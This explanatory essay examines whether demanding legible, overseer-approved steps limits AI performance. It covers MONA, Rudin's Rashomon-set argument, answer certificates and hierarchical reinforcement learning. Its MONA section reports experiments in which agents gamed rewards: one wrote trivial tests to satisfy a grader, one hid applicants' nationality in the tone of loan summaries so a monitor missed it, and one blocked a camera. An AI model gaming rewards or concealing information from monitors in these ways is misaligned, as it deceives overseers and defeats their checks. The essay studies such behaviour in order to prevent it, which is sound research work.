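Monitoring relies on someone recognising misbehaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for cases where nobody can. It targets *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A chatbot can do this in one step by flattering its user. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action sets up a later one that earns the reward, and neither would be enough alone.

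In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action *a* in state *s* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected future rewards.

The second term gives reinforcement learning most of its power, because it credits an early action for rewards that arrive much later. It also credits the agent for tampering with a sensor if the tampering eventually pays. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces that term. The agent maximises

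*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's approval.

During training, the agent takes an action and receives any immediate reward, which is often zero in the middle of a task. The overseer estimates how much the action helps with the rest of the task, without observing what it actually leads to. Training then makes the agent more or less likely to take that action based on the sum of the reward and the estimate, and nothing that happens later changes the credit. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look promising to the overseer. A step that prepares for a reward hack gets no extra credit unless the overseer approves of it.

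MONA requires a legible task decomposition, in which each step makes sense to the overseer, but it does not require the agent to reveal its thinking within a step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI grader scored the tests for correctness but was not asked to check whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the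 measured reward but did better on high-quality tests it had never seen. The designers cared about performance on those tests, so by their measure legibility improved performance. The results came from ten training runs per method.

The design left some doubt about why MONA worked. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, agreed that trivial tests can be correct, so a grader that scored only correctness would not mark them down. He thought the AI grader had probably also given higher marks to more thorough tests, as a human would. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

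The second environment bears directly on readable steps. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality was

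0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored well above this, close to the maximum of 1, while its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it stressed how little disposable income was left. Every sentence was readable, and the monitor found nothing wrong. Switching the nationality on the applications, and nothing else, sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score, while the MONA agent's score stayed close to 0.4.

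The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality. The experiment shows that a legible format and a reward for each step are not enough to prevent concealment if the final outcome also shapes how the agent writes its steps.

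The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The agent pushed in a single box, as intended, under one-step optimisation, but learned to block the camera when optimised over a longer horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast using the published code.

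### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a brilliant plan whose steps make no sense to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder but which turned out to be excellent. They think it would have been difficult, if not impossible, for an agent to learn that move with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. He recalled that commentators found the move unusual but began to see its point after it was played. Some newer opening moves are harder to justify, but players can often see why they work by looking about ten moves ahead.

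Evaluating a move is easier than inventing it, so MONA can exceed its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove a lower bound. If an expert follows policy π, and the approval for each action is the reward the expert would go on to earn from there, then in every state *s*

V_MONA(*s*) ≥ V_π(*s*).

The MONA agent provably does at least as well as an agent that imitates the expert perfectly, if optimisation is perfect and the estimate of the expert's prospects is correct. The proof does not show how large the improvement will be, but Lindner expects it to be substantial in work such as research, where he often recognises a good proposal that he would not have thought of.

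A designer can recover some performance by letting the agent optimise several steps ahead, but this leaves more room for reward hacking. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step within which the system could not do catastrophic harm or start a plan that people could not reverse. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them. The experiments show that the mechanism works, but they provide little evidence of how much performance a useful system would lose by adopting it.

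### Tasks that may not split

Stuhlmüller himself identified a hard case for factored cognition. A student who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has spent weeks building concepts and intuitions. A crowd of people with 15 minutes each would have to replace that with written messages, and he was not sure how they could.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a similar problem for approval in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, which discusses a proposal he later identified with MONA. Suppose an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel. An overseer who has not followed the design can't tell whether this is an excellent idea. She also has to pick out the useful email from perhaps a million that look equally reasonable, because the agent is indifferent to whether the plane gets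 built. Byrnes concludes that she would have to redo much of the project herself, and that the tax would be "super high" for very advanced AI, though possibly zero or negative for the systems of the time.

Supporters of legible steps can reply that the people in Stuhlmüller's scheme can use the scheme itself to ask how best to split a problem, and can spend more effort on that question than on any single piece. The steps also need not be tiny, since MONA works with any unit that the overseer can judge. In the comments on a post about MONA by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one of the three pointed out that the overseer sees everything the agent has done so far, and recommended also showing her the immediate result of each action. The agent could also explain why its action is a good idea, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations give the agent another way to mislead her.

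These answers only partly solve the problem. An overseer with AI assistance and a full record can judge larger steps, but reading the record takes longer as the project grows. Byrnes's objection is therefore stronger for work that depends on unwritten intuition about the problem than for work that people already share through reports and reviews.

### Steps that merely look good

MONA removes an agent's incentive to set up future rewards, but the agent still gains by making its current step look as good as possible. Byrnes expects the agent's explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the overseer can't check them. He accepts, though, that this is much less bad than an agent manipulating people into helping it escape.

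Farquhar, Lindner and Shah similarly reply that a single step offers fewer opportunities for deception than a long series, and that an agent that games one step is more likely to be useless than catastrophic. In the programming environment, the agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected output for each test. Such code is long, so the team penalised length. They do not claim to have solved single-step hacks, and would combine MONA with methods that help overseers judge better.

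A harder version of the objection is that an overseer may approve a long-term plan because they foresee that it will succeed, but not how. Filan gives an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, predicts that the finished book will sell well and approves, without realising that it will sell well because it is effective propaganda. The overseer would have had no special reason to approve without predicting the sales, and would have refused if they had also foreseen the propaganda. Lindner thought a human overseer was unlikely to have this partial foresight, but agreed that it could arise if the overseer relied on a prediction market, where traders might bet on a plan's success without caring how it came about.

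One of the team's experiments supports the worry. In the loan task, they based approval on how well a separate, fixed model made the decision from the agent's summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though it was optimising only one step ahead. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on how well it turns out, so she loses the most obvious way to check her own judgement.

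Grading steps also conflicts with monitoring them. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a chain of thought for looking acceptable may make it a less faithful record, but they think some forms of process supervision could improve a model's behaviour enough to justify the risk. A developer could try to get both benefits by grading the model's proposed actions but not its chain of thought. However, the same network writes both, so training it to make its proposals look good could still change how it writes its chain of thought.

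## The case that the trade-off is small or avoidable

Three separate arguments suggest that requiring legible steps often need not lower a system's performance, although people who would require them and people who would let the system choose its own usually agree that it does. First, a legible decomposition may make a task easier to learn, so the system performs better after realistic training even if its best possible performance is lower. Second, on many tasks a simple model may perform about as well as the best complex one, so the best possible performance hardly falls. Third, a system that solves a problem by opaque means may still be able to give people an answer they can check.

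### Structure helps learning

This argument assumes that a learner trained on the right intermediate steps needs fewer examples than one trained only on final results, and that people often already know useful steps. If both are true, a system with legible steps can outperform an unrestricted one on the same training budget, as the legible van planner did.

Learning theory supports the first premise. Suppose a system applies the same unknown rule *T* times in a row, and only the last output counts as the answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the examples show every intermediate output, the number of examples needed does not depend on *T*, provided the set of possible rules is not too flexible. If the examples show only questions and answers, the number can grow in proportion to *T*. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives a bound for the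 hard cases, which it credits to Joshi and colleagues. To reach an error rate of *ε*, the learner needs at least on the order of

*dT*/*ε*

examples, where *d* measures how varied the possible rules are. Computing time matters too. For some simple rules, learning from final answers alone is computationally hard under standard assumptions, although learning from the steps is efficient.

These are worst cases, and the opposite can happen. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules that all give the same answer after two steps. A learner needs no examples to predict that answer but needs many to learn the rule.

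Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, make a similar case for self-driving cars. To confirm that an end-to-end system fails less than once in a billion trips, engineers need on the order of a billion test trips, because with far fewer they would probably see no failures either way. Now suppose that a modular system overlooks a car only if its camera and its radar both miss it. Engineers can measure the two rates separately and use

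P(both miss) ≤ *c* × P(camera misses) × P(radar misses),

where *c* limits how much more often the radar fails when the camera has failed. If each sensor misses one car in 1,000 and the failures are independent (*c* = 1), the system overlooks one car in a million, and engineers can establish this with thousands of examples instead of millions. But if fog affects both sensors, so that the radar misses half the cars that the camera misses, *c* is 500 and the system overlooks one car in 2,000. The saving therefore depends on the designers knowing how their modules fail together. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also acknowledge an advantage of end-to-end training, which is that nobody has to supervise the individual modules.

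None of these theorems requires the steps to be readable. A learner would benefit just as much from correct intermediate steps in an obscure code. Legibility helps because people can supply and correct steps they understand. Some reinforcement learning systems with subgoals in ordinary language have outperformed systems that learned their own subgoals.

The main objection is that the advantage may disappear as data and computing grow. A simple calculation shows when. Suppose that human steps leave a permanent error *a*, so the legible learner's error after *n* examples is *a* + *d*/*n*, while the end-to-end learner's is *dT*/*n*. The legible learner leads as long as

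*n* < *d*(*T* − 1)/*a*.

With *d* = 10, *T* = 100 and a permanent error of 5% (invented figures), the legible system performs better until there are 19,800 examples. With a permanent error of 0.05%, it performs better until there are 1,980,000. A Go program that generates its own games would soon pass both points, but a hospital with records of a few thousand patients would reach neither. Sutton's history of AI fits this pattern.

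Researchers can test the argument by training systems with and without the legibility requirement at several budgets. If the legible system's lead disappears or reverses at a budget developers can afford, the argument fails for that task. If the legible system is already behind at small budgets, people probably did not know useful steps for the task.

### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table that lists each person's age and number of past offences. She found that complex models often do no better on such data than much simpler ones.

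One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors into account, but a model with three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. This does not show that a simple model can match the best complex one, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable model predicted defaults equally well.

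Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them, so interpretability improved accuracy.

Rudin's explanation for such results is the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman had named the underlying effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set for a class of models *F* and a tolerance *θ* as

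{*f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ error(best model in *F*) + *θ*},

with errors measured on the training data. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and *θ* is one percentage point, every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time belongs to the set.

The argument's first premise is that limited, noisy data cannot distinguish between many different models. Two people with identical records may behave differently after release, and no model can predict both correctly from those records. The Rashomon set, the set of models with close to the best accuracy, is therefore often large. If it is large enough, some complicated models in it will be surrounded by similar models that are also accurate. The second premise is that simple functions can approximate complicated ones well enough for at least one of these neighbours to be simple. For example, many curves fit widely scattered points almost as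 well as a wavy curve drawn through them. If the band these curves occupy is wide enough, a nearly straight line fits inside it.

The argument needs the premise about approximation because a million nearly tied models could all be complicated if no simple function came close to any of them. The conclusion is therefore only that a large set probably contains a simple model. A simple model must also be one that people can follow, and Rudin has in mind models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

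Semenova and colleagues fitted decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, to 52 data sets and found the same pattern every time. Added complexity reduced the error at first, but then the error hardly changed while accurate models made up a shrinking share of the model class. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains that adding complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. The experiment shows that extra depth soon stops helping a tree, but it doesn't show that a tree can match every other kind of model.

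Even if a good simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that methods that explicitly search for small models took much longer to train. Requiring an interpretable model may thus reduce accuracy very little but still take more computing. Rudin considers the extra computing worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that there is "often no excuse" to keep using black boxes.

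Rudin's cases may not generalize, because they come mostly from tables with meaningful columns. A single pixel in an image means little, and even in tables, some outcomes depend on many features acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that when such interactions dominate, models that add up a separate contribution from each feature lose accuracy.

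Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, largely accepts this limit. If a photograph contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair", so there is little noise to create a large Rashomon set. Rudin says the same of computer vision and language generally, and that complex neural networks dominate both. The 2018 paper had offered a partial answer for images, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical heads or feathers from its training images. It was about as accurate as the networks it was adapted from. People can see which parts it matched, but the network still learns what counts as similar.

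More recent results on tabular data also challenge the argument. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, includes the explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up learned curves for individual features and some feature pairs. The benchmark gives each method an Elo rating and reports how much lower the best method's error is than that method's, averaged across data sets. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the standings for October 2026, which cover 99 methods on 51 data sets.

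| Standings | Interpretable model's Elo | Top method's Elo | Best method's error, compared with the interpretable model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,292 | 1,569 | 14.4% lower |
| October 2026 | 1,254 | 1,957 | 20.6% lower |

The Elo gap corresponds to the top method winning on about 83% of data sets in 2025 and about 98% in 2026. In the 2026 standings, the interpretable model still beat random forests, a popular kind of black box. It lost to well-tuned boosted trees, and by a much wider margin to large networks pretrained on many tables. These results count against Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks could not make meaningful progress on many noisy problems.

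These benchmark results are not conclusive. Some of the data sets, such as one on the strength of concrete, are probably much less noisy than arrest records. A benchmark with fixed data also leaves out the benefit Rudin saw in New York, where people improved the data after reading the model. But it is no longer safe to assume that simple models perform nearly as well as complex ones, even on tabular data.

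In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested a different form of interpretability. They added a layer that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts that people can understand, plus a remainder. They trained models with and without the layer across a thousandfold range of computing power and found that it reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Their largest model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because those models had more training, only the comparison with and without the layer isolates the effect of interpretability on performance. The layer shows which concepts influenced a word, but does not divide a long task into readable steps.

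Rudin's argument therefore applies to task decomposition only by analogy. If many ways of grouping the van's stops work almost equally well, one of them may match the districts that dispatchers already know. Nobody can assume such a match for a task that has only one good method.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a quick test for a large Rashomon set, running many different algorithms to see whether they perform alike. If they do, but a thorough search finds no simple model that performs nearly as well, that would be evidence against the argument. If one complex method clearly outperforms the others, as now often happens on TabArena, the argument gives little reason to expect an equally good simple model.

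### Finding and checking are different jobs

Someone who wants to factor 8,051 by hand might divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed only at the 23rd prime number, 83. Someone who receives the answer needs a single multiplication:

83 × 97 = 8,051.

Finding the prime factors of a very large number is so much harder than checking them by multiplication that widely used encryption relies on the difference. The person checking does not need to know whether the solver used division, a lucky guess or a neural network.

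Some answers come with a *certificate*, extra information that makes them easy to check. If a system can produce the certificate with little extra work, and people only need to know that the answer is correct, the system can search in whatever way works best, because only the answer and its certificate have to be legible.

Programmers already use this idea. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives the example of an ancient method for finding the greatest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, an extended version returns 6 together with the equation

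3 × 18 − 1 × 48 = 6.

Both numbers are divisible by 6, and any number that divides both also divides the left side, so 6 is their greatest common divisor. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes a software library whose developers rewrote its algorithms in the mid-1990s to supply certificates. Users then found no errors in its graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use. According to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), McConnell and colleagues have suggested that every algorithm should supply certificates.

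One example is from July 2026, when the AI system Claude Fable helped to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that certain polynomial maps that are reversible near every point must be reversible overall. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains that a brief calculation verifies the counterexample. One quantity equals −2 everywhere, which makes the map reversible near every point, yet three different inputs give the same output. Tao thought that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map, since about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample with proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

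Many tasks, such as making a 30-year vaccine forecast, have no such certificate. Others have one for only some claims. A dispatcher can confirm that a route meets every deadline by adding up the travel times, but nobody knows how to give a short proof, for every set of addresses, that no shorter route exists.

A certificate can also be sound without revealing how the system found the answer. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong note that the AI did not explain the counterexample. They could explain which terms appear in it, but not their coefficients. Tao reconstructed much of the geometry, but had no fully satisfactory explanation for one crucial coincidence.

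For a mathematician, this leaves an interesting puzzle. For an overseer, it leaves a gap, because a correct answer can still serve a purpose the overseer would reject. If 1,000 routes would pass the dispatcher's checks, the planner's choice among them can carry

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

of information that the checks do not control. The loan summaries in the MONA experiment, which hid nationality in their tone, had the same weakness. A certificate covers only the property that someone thought to specify, so it can establish that a route is punctual without showing why the planner preferred it.

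Some researchers have tried to extend the approach to problems without ready-made certificates by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. The argument would fail for a class of tasks if systems that had to justify their answers solved clearly fewer problems even when a separate model did the explaining, or if checkers often accepted convincing but wrong justifications. It would also fail as an argument about safety if answers that passed every check caused serious harm.

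## What legible subgoals cost in reinforcement learning

Hierarchical reinforcement learning lets researchers directly test whether readable intermediate steps help or hinder a system, because the upper level must pass subgoals to the lower level. Researchers have tried expressing these subgoals as lists of numbers that only the network can interpret, target positions, English sentences, and codes that a network developed during training. The systems usually differ in other ways, so a difference in score does not always measure how much legibility reduces performance.

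### How the two levels work

Consider a simulated four-legged robot, which researchers call an ant, that has to walk through a maze. It must choose a force for every joint at every moment, and it earns a reward only at the exit. A *flat* policy learns to choose the joint forces directly. A two-level system divides the work as follows:

1. Every *c* steps, the upper policy observes the state and outputs a subgoal, such as a point two metres ahead.
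2. For the next *c* steps, the lower policy chooses joint forces based on the state and the subgoal.
3. The lower policy earns an *intrinsic reward* for approaching the subgoal, whether or not this helps with the maze.
4. The upper policy earns the maze's own reward, added up over the *c* steps.

This division makes the search much smaller. An agent that takes 100 steps with four possible actions at each has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences. An upper policy that picks one of eight subgoals every ten steps has 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible plans, provided the lower policy can reach each subgoal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adds that a shorter series of decisions makes it easier to work out which one led to a delayed reward, and that an agent can reuse skills in new tasks.

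A hierarchy can also lower the best possible performance. In the survey's example, a ready-made skill for opening doors saves an agent from learning the motor control, but may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Any fixed set of subgoals carries this risk, whether or not people can understand them. Requiring the subgoals to be legible restricts the choice further, and the effect of that requirement is easy to confuse with the effect of fixing the subgoals.

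### Goal vectors in FeUdal Networks

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes a DeepMind system whose subgoals are lists of numbers. Its upper level, the Manager, converts the game screen into a latent state *s*, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. It then outputs a goal vector *g*, a direction in which the latent state should move over the next ten steps. The lower level, the Worker, combines the recent goals with its own view of the screen to get a probability for each action. The network's design prevents the Worker from replacing the goals with a constant, so they always influence what it does.

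The Worker's intrinsic reward depends on direction:

*r*ₜ = (1/*c*) × Σ cos(*s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋ᵢ, *g*ₜ₋ᵢ), summed over *i* = 1, …, *c*.

The cosine is 1 if the latent state has moved exactly in the goal's direction, 0 if at right angles to it, and −1 if in the opposite direction. The Worker learns from a weighted sum of this reward and the game score, while the Manager learns only from the game score. When a stretch of play turns out better than expected, training shifts the Manager's goal towards the direction the latent state moved.

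Vezhnevets and colleagues could have trained both levels together by sending corrections from the Worker's actions back into the Manager. They avoided this because it would have turned the goals into internal variables with no meaning of their own. When they tested that version, it performed significantly worse. Giving each goal a definite meaning therefore helped, even though the meaning was only a direction in a space the network had learned for itself.

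Neither reward refers to anything a person would recognise, so one number in the goal vector could mix the player's height with the colour of the background. To interpret the goals in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, the researchers looked for the later screen that lay furthest in each goal's direction. Two of the most common targets were a ladder and a key, which other researchers had programmed as subgoals by hand. The system had no legibility requirement but still found some of the steps that people would have chosen, although people could see this only after a separate analysis.

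The system solved that room in under 200 million training steps and went on to score up to 2,600 points. A flat network with memory needed more than 300 million steps to solve the room, then made no further progress until about 900 million. But it did better on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*. Unreadable subgoals can therefore be better than none, but these results include no comparison with readable ones.

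### Options that disappear

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, gave their system even more freedom. An *option* is a small policy with its own rule for when to stop. The designers specified only the number of options. They trained the options, the stopping rules and the policy that chooses among options to maximise the task's reward, without subgoals or intrinsic rewards.

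Some of the learned options were readable. In a grid of four connected rooms, options tended to stop near the doorways, where a person might also put a subgoal. With two options in *Seaquest*, a submarine game, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. With eight options per game, the system outscored an early flat network on three of four Atari games.

But training also tended to make the options shorter and shorter, for a reason that is visible in the update rule. Write Q(*s*, *ω*) for the value of continuing with option *ω* in state *s*, and V(*s*) for the value of being free to choose again. Training makes the option more likely to stop when

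Q(*s*, *ω*) − V(*s*)

is negative. If the agent always chooses the best option, V(*s*) is the value of that best option, so the difference can be negative or zero but never positive. The updates therefore push options to stop sooner and never to last longer. Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding 0.01 to the difference, so that training lengthens an option whose value is within 0.01 of the best.

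Vezhnevets and colleagues describe two ways options collapse without such a correction. Either one option takes over the whole task, or the upper level switches options at every step and controls each action itself. Either way, no useful decomposition is left to read. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) attributes the problem to single actions always being enough to solve the task optimally. It describes a remedy called a deliberation cost, which requires a new option to be better than the current one by some margin before the agent switches.

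"The Option-Critic Architecture" shows that an outcome reward may not favour having separate steps, let alone readable ones. A designer who wants separate steps, readable or not, has to reward them or build them in.

### Robot poses as subgoals

HIRO, a system from Google Brain, uses subgoals that people can picture. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let the upper level specify a desired change in the ant's own position measurements, including its torso and limbs. The lower level's reward is minus the remaining distance to the target:

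*r*ₜ = −‖*s*ₜ + *g*ₜ − *s*ₜ₊₁‖.

If the target is three metres east and four metres north and the ant stays still, the reward is −5. If the ant reaches the target pose, the reward is 0. An observer could draw each subgoal as a second ant in the target pose. The drawing would show where the ant should go next, but not why the upper level chose that place.

Nachum and colleagues also built a version that expressed goals in a learned representation, as FeUdal Networks does, and compared the two versions on tasks where the ant had to reach a target. In Ant Push, the ant had to move a block out of its way, and in Ant Fall, it had to push a block into a chasm to make a bridge.

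| Success rate after up to 10 million steps | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals as positions (HIRO) | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Goals in a learned representation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A flat policy made almost no progress on these tasks. Nachum and colleagues attribute HIRO's advantage to its use of target positions, which give the lower level a useful reward from the first step, while a learned representation means little until training has shaped it. The more legible subgoals therefore led to much better performance on these tasks.

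The comparison is limited because FeUdal Networks' official code was not available, so the HIRO team recreated its main features inside their own system. FeUdal Networks was also designed for games with images, while the ant tasks provide a short list of measurements that already have clear meanings. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows how much HIRO depends on those measurements, since it performed poorly when the agent had only raw sensor readings and not its coordinates. Part of the benefit of readable subgoals therefore came from the designers, who had already chosen useful measurements to describe the world.

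### How much a set of subgoals can lose

A subgoal vocabulary may be unable to express the best plan. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out an upper limit on the resulting loss. Let Ψ be the rule that turns a state and a goal into low-level behaviour. Its *sub-optimality* is the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best unrestricted policy and the value of the best policy that can act only through Ψ:

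SubOpt(Ψ) = max over *s* of [V*(*s*) − V_hier(*s*)].

This is the ceiling tax of the vocabulary. The simplest version of the theorem covers an upper level that picks a new goal at every step. Suppose that for every action in every state there is some goal that leads to nearly the same next state, with the probability of any outcome differing by at most *ε*. Then

SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ 2*γR*ε / (1 − *γ*)²,

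where *R* is the size of the largest reward and *γ* is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. A similar result holds for goals that last several steps.

The limit is loose. With *γ* = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 100. An *ε* of 0.001 guarantees a loss of at most 19.8, but if *ε* is more than about 0.005, the limit exceeds 100 and is uninformative.

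Still, the theorem implies that if *ε* is zero, the loss is zero, whether the goals are words or unlabelled numbers. A readable vocabulary therefore does not lower the best achievable performance as long as it can produce every useful behaviour. The theorem can show that a vocabulary is good enough, but not that it is too poor. For example, a vocabulary with no way to make the ant fall over has a large *ε*, because the theorem counts every action, but it probably loses nothing of value. The theorem also assumes that both levels act optimally, so it leaves out the difficulty of learning.

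The main drawback of using the complete state as a goal is that it makes learning harder. No information is lost, but if the state is a camera image, the upper level has to output an entire target image. Nachum and colleagues used their theorem to design a better way to learn a compact goal representation, and their method outperformed existing ones on several simulated robot tasks. The zeros in the HIRO comparison may therefore reflect a poor way of learning unreadable goals rather than a general weakness of such goals.

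### Instructions in English

Positions and sentences are both readable, but a sentence such as "put the red ball in front of the blue one" covers many positions at once. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) used sentences as subgoals in a simulated world where an agent can push coloured objects around. A program checks whether a sentence is true of the scene, and the lower policy gets a reward when it makes its instruction true. If an attempt fails, the training method relabels it with a sentence that describes the result, so the agent also learns from failures.

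The researchers first tested the lower policy by itself. They compared English instructions with a code in which another network compressed each sentence into a list of numbers. The network could reconstruct every sentence perfectly from the code, but the code did not preserve a sentence's parts, so the codes for two instructions about red balls could have nothing in common. The researchers also withheld from training every instruction with "red" in its first half, to test whether the agent could carry out combinations it had never practised.

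| Instructions completed per episode | English | Non-compositional code |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions used in training | 21.5 | 6.3 |
| Randomly held-out instructions | 21.5 | 5.8 |
| Unseen combinations with "red" | 8.1 | 0.8 |

When there were few instructions, giving each one an arbitrary label worked as well as English or better. As the number of instructions grew, labels did worse than English, because learning one label taught the agent nothing about the others, while English instructions shared parts that it could reuse.

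A code can have reusable parts without being legible. Suppose someone replaced every English word in the experiment with a made-up symbol, always using the same symbol for the same word. People could no longer read the instructions, but a network that learns word meanings from scratch should do just as well, because the structure would be unchanged. The experiment is therefore evidence that a compositional code is better than a non-compositional one. It also suggests that designers who need a compositional code can use English words without losing performance, which is a weaker claim than that readable steps improve performance.

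The researchers then added an upper policy that gave the lower one a new instruction every five steps. The three tasks were to arrange objects to satisfy ten conditions at once, order them by colour, and sort them around a central object. Each task gave a reward only when everything was in place. The full system solved all three, a flat learner solved two, and HIRO and option-critic solved none.

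Those two systems had much less help than Jiang and colleagues' system. Its upper policy picked from a list of 80 sentences, which the designers had chosen to cover the relevant relationships, instead of composing its own. The lower policy also learned from a program that could describe any scene and check any instruction. The paper acknowledges that this supplied "a substantial amount of pre-defined structure". The lower-policy experiment is a fairer test of the goal language because both versions had the same supervision.

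### A learned task language

A code can have reusable parts without being English. *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes TALAR, a system that develops such a code. It starts with 100,000 recorded movements of coloured balls, each with a description in English. One group of networks takes in the scene before and after a movement and picks out objects. Another outputs a 1 or a 0 for each of several unnamed relationships between those objects. Training adjusts all these networks so that their output helps a language model guess words blanked out of the English description. The resulting string of ones and zeros is the *task language*. A separate network learns to translate English instructions into it.

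Pang and colleagues compared TALAR with policies that received English instructions through BERT, a pretrained language model, or as a separate label for each sentence. With phrasings used in training, TALAR completed 99.9% of instructions, the policy with separate labels completed 86.5%, and two versions that used BERT completed 64.0% and 60.7%. With new phrasings, TALAR completed 78.3% and the best alternative completed 64.2%. The policies that used BERT had to learn that different phrasings meant the same thing while also learning to move the balls, whereas TALAR's translator had already removed the variation in phrasing.

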